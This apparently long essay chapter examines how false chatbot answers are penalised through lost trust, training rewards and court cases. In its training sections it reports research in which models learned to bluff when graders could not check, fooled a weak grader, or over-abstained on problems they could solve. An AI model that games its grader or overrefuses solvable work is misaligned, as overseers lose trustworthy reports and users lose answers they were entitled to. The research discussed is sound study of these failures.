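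A news organisation usually can't control how an AI assistant summarises its articles, but it loses some trust when the assistant gets them wrong. In BBC research reported by the EBU and BBC, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Focus group participants tended to blame the AI tool for a wrong date, but blamed the named source more when the mistake changed the meaning of the story. Publishers may lose readers as well, since Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports that AI answers draw people away from their sites. The BBC has an obvious interest in these findings, but the pattern of blame is plausible for anyone named beside someone else's words.

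People who blame "AI technology" put little pressure on any particular company. If they respond by using all chatbots less, careful providers suffer along with careless ones, and no provider gains much by being more accurate than its rivals. The same thing can happen when a failure becomes public. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes three hikers who needed rescuing on Mount Shasta in California after planning their trip with Google's Gemini. According to the county sheriff, Gemini had advised them to take far too little food and water, though it is unclear how much the hikers themselves were to blame. The sheriff's office then warned visitors against relying only on AI to plan a trip. That advice is sensible, but it gives nobody a reason to choose a more accurate chatbot.

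Providers can also reduce the penalty by telling people to expect errors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that AI systems were prone to errors and that people should "not blindly trust everything they say", according to SUCCESS's *How to Fact-Check Chatbot Answers Without Slowing Down Work*. The warning is true and helps users, but as in the Confidence Game, somebody who expects occasional failures will treat the next one as normal and may not ask whether the company could have prevented it.

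### Whether people leave

After Ipsos told people that AI summaries might contain mistakes, 45% said they would be less likely to use generative AI for news, including 50% of those aged 35 and over. Providers would have had good reason to worry if even a quarter of these people had followed through. But BBC and Ipsos had reason to doubt these intentions, because some focus group participants went back to skimming as soon as a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names.

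Figures for actual use, however, suggest growth. The survey cites the Reuters Institute's 2025 finding that 7% of people who get news online used AI assistants for it. The institute's 2026 report put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, though the two figures may not cover quite the same people. Still, the EBU and BBC published their critical audit in October 2025, between the two reports, and there is no sign that the audience shrank.

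Use of chatbots for all purposes grew much faster. Kaiser (2026), in *Is AI lying to us?*, reports that ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 900 million in 2026. By November 2023, two American lawyers were already well known for relying on cases ChatGPT had invented, but their story evidently didn't stop hundreds of millions of people from trying it.

Growth of this kind doesn't show that errors didn't hurt ChatGPT. It might have grown faster without them, and people may have judged correctly that it was useful despite its mistakes. The models also improved over those years, so new users in 2026 did not face the same error rate as new users in 2023. To measure the penalty, researchers would have to follow one provider's users after a well-publicised failure and compare them with a rival's users over the same weeks, which none of the works discussed here did.

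Few people are likely to switch, because a user who catches one chatbot in an error rarely knows whether another would have done better. Many people also read AI answers at the top of a search page they use anyway, so they can lose trust in those answers and still keep using the page.

Public audits might improve accuracy even if no user leaves, because companies dislike bad publicity. In its first audit, published in early 2025, the BBC found that 19% of the AI answers citing its content had introduced factual errors. In its next round, the share of answers with any significant issue was lower. Publicity may have caused the drop, but the models may also have been improving for other reasons.

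### Customers who test before they buy

The case for reputation is stronger where the customer is a business. A hospital group choosing a chatbot for its patients can put 1,000 questions to each candidate and have its own staff mark the answers, rather than wait for somebody to notice an error. A system that is right 90% of the time will make about 100 mistakes and one that is right 95% of the time about 50, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. An individual who asks either system ten questions will get, on average, one mistake at most, and might well miss it.

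This kind of testing removes the main difficulty in the Confidence Game. The buyer sees results before she delegates anything, and she sees a failure rate instead of a single failure. She may also be deciding on a contract worth millions, so each percentage point of accuracy matters more to the provider than it would with a $60 subscription.

Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tests, which helps buyers who can't run their own. They also let a provider's customers, investors and competitors see when it falls behind. However, a provider that cared only about its rank could improve on the tested questions and neglect the rest, and many leaderboards test skills such as programming rather than factual accuracy.

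A well-known brand has more reputation to lose than a new company. Google earned people's trust through its search engine, and false AI answers on the same page could damage that trust. A bank that offers a chatbot under its own name is in a similar position, because its customers will probably blame the bank for false answers. People also blame news publishers for an AI system's errors, but the bank, unlike the publishers, chose its supplier and can threaten to replace it. The bank therefore has a reason to use its money and technical staff to press the provider for accuracy, which its customers could not do themselves.

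This case is mostly an argument about what sensible buyers would do, and none of the studies above measured how often accuracy decides a contract. Buyers' tests also help the woman in the pharmacy only indirectly. She benefits if the free chatbot on her phone uses the same model that the hospital group tested, and if the group tested it on the kinds of question she asks. If the provider keeps its most accurate model for paying businesses, their tests give her little protection.

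Losing a contract also doesn't change the model. Somebody at the company has to connect the lost sales with particular false answers, as the note did for the simulated shops, and then train the model to give better ones.

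## Penalties for false answers during training

A provider can penalise false answers while it trains the model, without waiting for lost sales. In reinforcement learning, a common form of fine-tuning, the model answers many questions and a program or a person scores each answer. Developers call the score a reward, even when it is negative. With GRPO, a widely used method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Low scores can make false answers rarer, but Butlin and Viebahn would not call them sanctions, since nothing is bad for the model.

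### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models go on hallucinating largely because the usual scoring rewards guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess is always worth making. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but no chance if it abstains. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

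Kalai and his co-authors also prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a model trained only to predict text should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Better scoring in later training can't supply the missing birthdays and can at most teach the model to say that it doesn't know them.

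*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines ten popular tests, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such tests to choose between models and training methods, so a habit of guessing tends to survive if it raises scores. In the paper's example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above the company's GPT-5-mini on accuracy because it gets slightly more questions right. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

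The paper's argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the tests cause. The paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, may also slightly understate the responsibility of developers, who can choose their own training rewards whatever the public tests measure.

### A penalty that matches the stakes

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let t be how sure a model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

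p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = [p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t]/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. The table gives this average at three thresholds.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
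| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third. If the woman in the pharmacy wanted to be at least 99% certain before taking a tablet, the matching penalty would be 99 points.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the user and the purpose. They instead propose putting a threshold in a test's instructions, as some human exams do. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues mainly add telling the model what the penalty is.

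The rule works only if the model can tell, to some extent, which of its answers are likely to be wrong, as the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could.

### Training with penalties

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. The training questions came from a set called CRAG, and the tests used new CRAG questions and three other sets. These are the CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, with access to retrieved documents.

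| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Abstentions scored the same as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Abstentions scored above errors | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained without an incentive to abstain. That tradeoff is good for anyone who can look elsewhere when the model abstains. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

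The model also made fewer errors on the sets it hadn't trained on. But on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it was right on 15.0% of questions and wrong on 15.9%. Its answers were slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and a model that followed the rule perfectly would have abstained whenever the odds were that poor, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should.

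A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best average score to a speaker who states her true confidence. Theirs is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. If the model states confidence c, the full reward is

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one

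Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. It scores 0.27 on average if it states 90% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules would fail here. If a logarithmic rule replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average. A model would do better to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state zero confidence, which would earn 0.

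The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions from the HotpotQA question set, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model answered 63.0% of questions correctly after ordinary training for accuracy, and 62.1% after training with the Brier score. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training, but 3 points after training with the Brier score.

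The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other question sets, the gap was 40 points before any of this training. Ordinary training widened it to 46, while training with the Brier score narrowed it to 21. With the Brier score, the model's confidence was still a poor guide on unfamiliar questions.

### Models that stop answering

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering, and training that encourages abstention sometimes produces a model that rarely answers. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method, which finds questions the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts and trains it to answer "I don't know" to them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the original model. A model trained with their own method abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

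According to *KARL* (2026), even a three-way reward can lead a model to abstain every time. Early in training, a model that is often wrong produces many groups of attempts that contain only errors and abstentions. The abstentions score above the group's average, so they become more common. Once the model always abstains, all its attempts score the same, so it stops learning. Wei and colleagues used the same reward without this happening, perhaps because their models were right often enough at the start. *KARL* proposes that the model first explore what it can answer, and only then learn when to abstain.

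The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. Wei and colleagues found that a reward of 0.5 raised abstentions on CRAG from 24.0% to 33.7% but lowered errors only from 19.4% to 15.8%. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model that was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. When the reward for "I don't know" was far enough above the average reward for an answer, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems. It must have stopped answering many that it could solve, whereas a well-calibrated model would have kept answering the easy ones.

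*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. It rewards abstaining more on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and less if the model starts refusing too often overall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) shows that excessive abstention isn't inevitable. Its small model became better at declining unanswerable questions and more accurate on answerable ones, with only a small rise in needless refusals.

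### Penalties stated in the prompt

Users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can tell it the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and his co-authors gave four leading models 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without telling them how answers would be scored. The stated scoring gave partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. The table shows average scores per question with a penalty of 1. In the last column, the model also answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

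| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they were told the scoring, and they abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but still far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the consistency check, so it would have done better to answer nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

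The statement mostly changed which questions the models answered and gave them no new knowledge. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, three of the models got about as many questions right as before. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46% correct, probably because it had been abstaining on about a third of the questions and now guessed.

A threat is vaguer than a stated penalty because it doesn't specify how sure the model should be. The warning about lost reputation in the simulated market worked well on only two of the four models. Threatening a chatbot therefore gives a user little reason to trust its next answer more.

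Developers have also tried to train models to respond to a stated penalty. In the first attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, with a different threshold for each training question, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold in the prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how GRPO scales scores. The usual version subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose four of eight attempts are abstentions and four are errors. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 0 and −1, and with a penalty of 9, they are 0 and −9. After scaling, both cases give 1 and −1, so the larger penalty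 has no more effect than the smaller one. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the model could hardly learn what the threshold meant.

He and colleagues left out the division. The largest penalties could then have outweighed everything else, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. At a threshold of 0.9, however, its accuracy was still about nine points below what the user had asked for.

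### Falsehoods the grader can't catch

All these methods need a grader that recognises wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the grader catches only half of the errors, scoring the rest as right. A wrong answer then loses 1 point on average instead of 3, so answering scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, not 75%. If the grader catches only a quarter, a wrong answer loses no points on average, and guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. The share of errors caught is the detection probability q from the conditions for human honesty, and a low q weakens a training penalty in the same way.

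q is high for questions with a known answer, but much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. Human raters may then reward whatever sounds right, including the long explanations and confident wording that swayed participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders can also mark a bluff as correct. If users prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", a provider that trains on their approval will reinforce the confident answer even when it is false.

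Bottman and Oblomkov studied the problem with computer programs. A model had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. It could prove a program buggy by giving an input on which it failed, but no test can prove that a program always works. The reward therefore paid an amount b whenever the model answered "correct", without checking, and an amount r for "buggy" with an input that really exposed the fault. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt pays only if the input works, which happens with some probability p, so honesty should survive training if

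p × r > b

If the model finds a working input seven times in ten, r must be more than about 1.43 times b. The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and the school mathematics problems. No training run that met the condition ended in near-total bluffing. Some runs just below it also avoided this, because the model became better at proving its honest answers before bluffing became dominant.

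Increasing the reward for honest attempts helped only up to a point. When p × r was three times b, two models trained on programs had learned to report bugs that weren't there, and they labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

In one version of the logic task, training taught the model to bluff, but the researchers could still read the right verdict from its internal activity. The reward had changed what the model said without removing the information it needed to answer truthfully.

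OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report after its main answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. A separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and admissions in it don't lower the main answer's score. In one example, the prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrongly labelled its sentences with those numbers, then admitted in the report that it had missed the word counts.

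Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it did not confess to about 9% of its violations. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well.

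OpenAI's scheme removes the motive to hide a mistake that a pharmacist may have, but it can't make a model confess a mistake it doesn't recognise. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from a model that was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. If a model makes a false statement about two medicines because its training text was wrong, it has no recognised mistake to confess. Confessions also don't prevent false answers, and they protect a user only if she sees them or the provider acts on them. OpenAI presents the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

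### Compared with punishing people

Unlike most human sanctions, the penalties for a model's false answers come before any customer has used it. The grader often has the right answer and knows which model produced the error, so falsehoods are easy to detect and trace for the questions used in training. Difficulty with these two steps is what most weakens human sanctions. A user who later receives a false answer plays no part in these penalties, and her complaint affects the model only if the provider collects it and trains on it.

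Human sanctions work mostly because speakers expect them, but a model in use doesn't need to expect a penalty because training has already changed how likely it is to give each answer. In much the same way, the man in the pharmacy queue tells the truth out of habits he formed long ago. Such habits work even when nobody is checking, but they may not suit new circumstances. A pharmacist who moves to a children's ward can see that mistakes there are more dangerous and take more care. The model studied by He and colleagues became more careful only when the prompt stated a higher threshold, and Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users rarely state one.

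The provider also sets the model's penalty for a false answer, although the user suffers most of the harm. A high penalty makes the model abstain more often, which may annoy users and lower its rank on accuracy tests. With the invented figures used earlier, a false answer cost the provider only 15 cents in lost subscriptions. A provider in that position has little reason to train its chatbot with the 99-point penalty that would suit a question about combining medicines.

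## Court-imposed penalties on providers and users

A false answer may cost a chatbot's provider only a few cents in lost subscriptions, but a lawsuit over it could cost millions. Courts can't fine the chatbot, which owns nothing, so they look for a person or company that should pay. This is usually the provider, a business that put the chatbot on its website, or someone who passed the answer on. What the injured person must prove depends largely on whether the answer harmed his reputation, finances or health.

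### Defamation in the United States

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things a person must prove to win a defamation suit: that the defendant communicated a statement about him to somebody else, which lawyers call publication; that it was a false statement of fact; that the defendant was at fault; and that the statement harmed his reputation. Courts have applied these tests in three prominent cases about AI.

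| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Keene v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | An activist had a criminal record and had committed sexual assault | An author was serving a life sentence for murdering three women |
| Who saw it | One journalist | Allegedly his children, colleagues, two strangers and many others | Allegedly family, friends and acquaintances |
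| Complaints to the provider | None | From December 2023 | From May 2025 |
| Ruling | OpenAI won (May 2025) | Whole case continues (24 July 2026) | Part of the case continues (14 September 2026) |

OpenAI won on summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after the parties have exchanged evidence. The Google rulings came at a much earlier stage, on motions to dismiss, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Neither judge has found that Google defamed anyone. In Delaware, where Robby Starbuck sued, a case can continue past this stage if it is merely possible that the plaintiff will win.

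James Keene, who served time for a drug offence and helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, sued over four AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin allowed his claims over three of them to proceed. One described him as serving life for "multiple convictions", another as serving life for three murders, and the third as being in a North Carolina prison. His claim over the fourth, which described him as convicted of drug trafficking, did not go forward. Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though a court later expunged the conviction.

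Accounts of the ruling differ slightly. Reason mentions a procedural complication about the North Carolina statement, while World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that the judge granted two of Google's requests for dismissal, refused two and let Keene amend his complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene amended it on 14 October, keeping the North Carolina statement and adding others from 2026.

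Publication is harder to prove for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because each user gets an answer in private. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google objected that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 statements he was suing over. Judge Adams (2026) found his allegations sufficient for now. Starbuck alleged that two people had asked him about things they had read in Google's AI output. He also alleged that the AI's output had stated that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and the judge would not rule out that this was true.

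The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason (2025), calls such admissions red herrings. He seems to be right, because a language model can produce an exact user count without access to any user records. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, and his lawyer has acknowledged that even the two people who approached him may be hard to identify.

### Statements of fact and disclaimers

OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never really be factual because they are probabilistic, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. American courts can avoid that question and the philosophical dispute over whether chatbots make assertions, because defamation law depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. In Starbuck's case, Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

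Riehl, the journalist in the Walters case, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court thought no reasonable reader in his position could have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms of use contained more. Riehl also knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He had the real lawsuit to compare with the answer, and within about 90 minutes he worked out that the accusation was false.

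Google cited this ruling in its defense against Keene and pointed to a notice that AI Overviews "may include mistakes". Judge Durkin did not consider the notice at this stage, because Keene's lawyer had run test searches and said no notice appeared. He also thought Riehl's situation was different, because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, and a summary that cites Wikipedia gives her little reason to open the article and discover that it doesn't support the claim. The surveys and click data described earlier support his reasoning, since most people don't regularly follow the links.

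A general disclaimer is an easy way for a provider to limit its liability. It may lower a user's default trust somewhat, but it accompanies every answer, so it can't help her tell which answers to doubt. The warning that ChatGPT couldn't open the document was much more useful to Riehl because it concerned the answer he was reading. If courts accepted general disclaimers as a complete defence, providers would have less reason to improve their answers.

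### What the provider knew

Fault is often the hardest element to prove against an AI company. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which despite its name means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The plaintiff must prove that the particular people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. But normally nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so nobody there knows whether it is true.

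Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. The Georgia court wanted evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, not just that ChatGPT sometimes made mistakes. Walters had no such evidence.

A complaint can give a provider the knowledge it otherwise lacks. Starbuck wrote public posts to Google in December 2023 and February 2024 and exchanged emails with an employee, who later told him that she hadn't been able to help and had resigned. He sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit date from 14 August or later. Volokh thinks Google's conduct might amount to actual malice if its executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and the company kept publishing them. Keene also says he complained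 three times, and that Google apologised and blamed an AI error.

Starbuck still has a good deal to prove. Judge Adams had not seen his letters and didn't know which statements they mentioned. She thought it possible that they listed the same 22 statements and reached the people who could have stopped them. But a language model can generate a new story each time someone asks, so an employee who learns of a false claim that a man was at the Capitol riot doesn't necessarily know that the model will later generate one about him shooting someone in the leg.

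The rule therefore tends to excuse a provider's first false statement about a public figure, and perhaps the first version of each new story. It gives the provider a good reason to act on complaints but a much weaker reason to prevent errors before anyone complains. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness, so they could sue over a first false statement if the provider had skipped a reasonable precaution.

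The last element, damage, also counted against Walters, who could show no actual loss. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, required him to identify specific harm. Judge Adams replied that emotional distress is enough there, and that Starbuck had described his fear that someone might attack him or his family. Keene's amended complaint demands at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another. Neither figure is a good guide to what a court would award. Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot when Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's suit in late 2025. Meta had avoided a ruling by settling a similar suit by Starbuck.

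### German orders to stop

German courts have acted faster, mostly by ordering Google to stop. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes a case involving the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview falsely stated that the company was known for dubious practices, because it had confused the publishers with other firms.

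In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for defamation in its AI Overviews. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court considered the overview a new statement that Google had assembled from other people's pages. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court also saw less need to protect AI Overviews than ordinary search results, because people can use the internet perfectly well without the overviews.

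On 24 September, a court in Aachen adopted the same reasoning in the case of a doctor who had left his job as a hospital's chief physician. When people searched for why he left, Google's AI Mode produced a serious criminal allegation and an account of court proceedings. The proceedings were real but involved another former professor. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that the doctor explained the mistake to Google in late August and that Google declined to act. The court then ordered Google to stop, without first hearing from it, and set fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google can still challenge the order.

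German courts can issue an order of this kind without proof that the defendant was at fault. The doctor got his within about a month of explaining the error, whereas Keene was still arguing about his complaint 16 months after he first wrote to Google. As in the American cases, Google pays nothing for the first false statement, but it could face a substantial penalty for repeating it. Even if the doctor had only a 10% chance of proving a particular repetition, Google's expected cost at the maximum fine would be €25,000.

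In June, a Berlin court disagreed with the Munich court and treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements. A perfume company had complained that an overview named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. The overview accurately repeated content from other websites, so the Berlin court could have reached the same result without disagreeing with Munich. Google announced an appeal in the Munich case but then settled, and no higher court has resolved the conflict.

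### Customers who rely on a wrong answer

A company may have to compensate someone who loses money because of its chatbot's false answer, even if the answer didn't damage that person's reputation. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. When he asked for the money, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website (Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) summarises the decision). It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the information accurate and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in compensation, before interest and fees.

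The airline is about as clear as a principal in proxy assertion can be, since it chose the chatbot and the question was about its own fares. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dealt with a harder case, which became public in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and that the chatbot's promise did not express the company's intentions. It found that the company was not at fault, because it had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

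These two decisions are compatible. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against a short list of its own rules, but no provider can check a general-purpose chatbot's answers against every university's website. A provider's duty should still increase with the likely harm, and an error about a university campus is much less serious than one about a drug dose.

### Injuries and defective products

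People have begun suing over physical harm as well. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says false medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A plaintiff like him could allege negligence, which requires proving that the company owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused his injury. He might prefer to claim that the chatbot is a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

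OpenAI rejects that approach. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company told a federal court in Florida in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't count as a product. That case concerns a mass shooting, but the same argument would also protect OpenAI in cases about false answers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, damage to reputation, invasions of privacy and damage to property used only for work. Moffatt, Starbuck and Keene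 therefore could not have used it to claim for the losses described above.

Even physical injuries may not always qualify, because the directive's preamble excludes information as such, including the contents of e-books. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a woman who followed the advice was hurt. A future court will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer about two medicines is a fault in the software or just wrong information.

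### Whether liability would silence useful answers

The best-known American precedent on this question, *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, also concerns bad advice in print. In 1988, two people picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that product liability law covers dangerous objects, not mistaken ideas. The court also worried that the threat of liability would discourage people from writing about practical subjects such as beekeeping.

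Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, American courts have recognised that a large award of damages can restrict speech just as a statute can. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the same reasoning should protect AI output. It thinks the danger is greater for AI developers than for newspapers, because developers can't read every sentence in advance as newspapers can. They might protect themselves by blocking whole subjects, starting with practical questions about health, cleaning chemicals or home repairs, which are among the most useful things people ask.

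The economic part of this objection is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer about medicines is worth $2 to the average user and earns the provider two cents, and that one answer in 10,000 does $1,000 of harm, or ten cents per answer on average. Users gain far more than they lose, but a provider that had to pay for all the harm would lose eight cents on each answer and would stop giving them unless it could charge more.

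Some signs of overblocking have already appeared. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. OpenAI never fully explained the list, but the threat is a likely reason Hood was on it. Such a block prevents true statements about him as well as false ones, and affects anyone else with the same name.

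But *Winter* helps AI companies less than it seems to. The publisher had neither written nor edited the mushroom book, whereas an AI provider's own system composes the answer. The court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too. A chatbot that recommends a dose partly resembles both the book and the chart, so both sides can argue from the precedent.

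Security Management reports that the Munich court rejected the free-speech defence more bluntly, holding that AI statements have no free-speech protection because they come from an algorithm. This doesn't fully answer FIRE, which is partly concerned that users would lose access to useful information, and that can happen whether or not the system that produced it has any rights.

Requiring proof of carelessness answers the objection better. In the example above, suppose an extra check would cost one cent per answer and prevent half the harm. A court could hold the provider liable for skipping the check but not for errors that remained after it. The provider would still earn one cent per answer and would have no reason to drop the subject. It would also be good for the provider to withhold some answers, if it withheld only those likely to be wrong.

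Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, similarly oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They want the law to encourage particular technical safeguards, and they examine how a system's design affects who is responsible. Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, might cover AI output. A system that only quotes other people's pages has a stronger claim to this protection than one that writes its own sentences. If courts adopt that distinction, providers will have a reason to quote more, which would also make answers easier to check.

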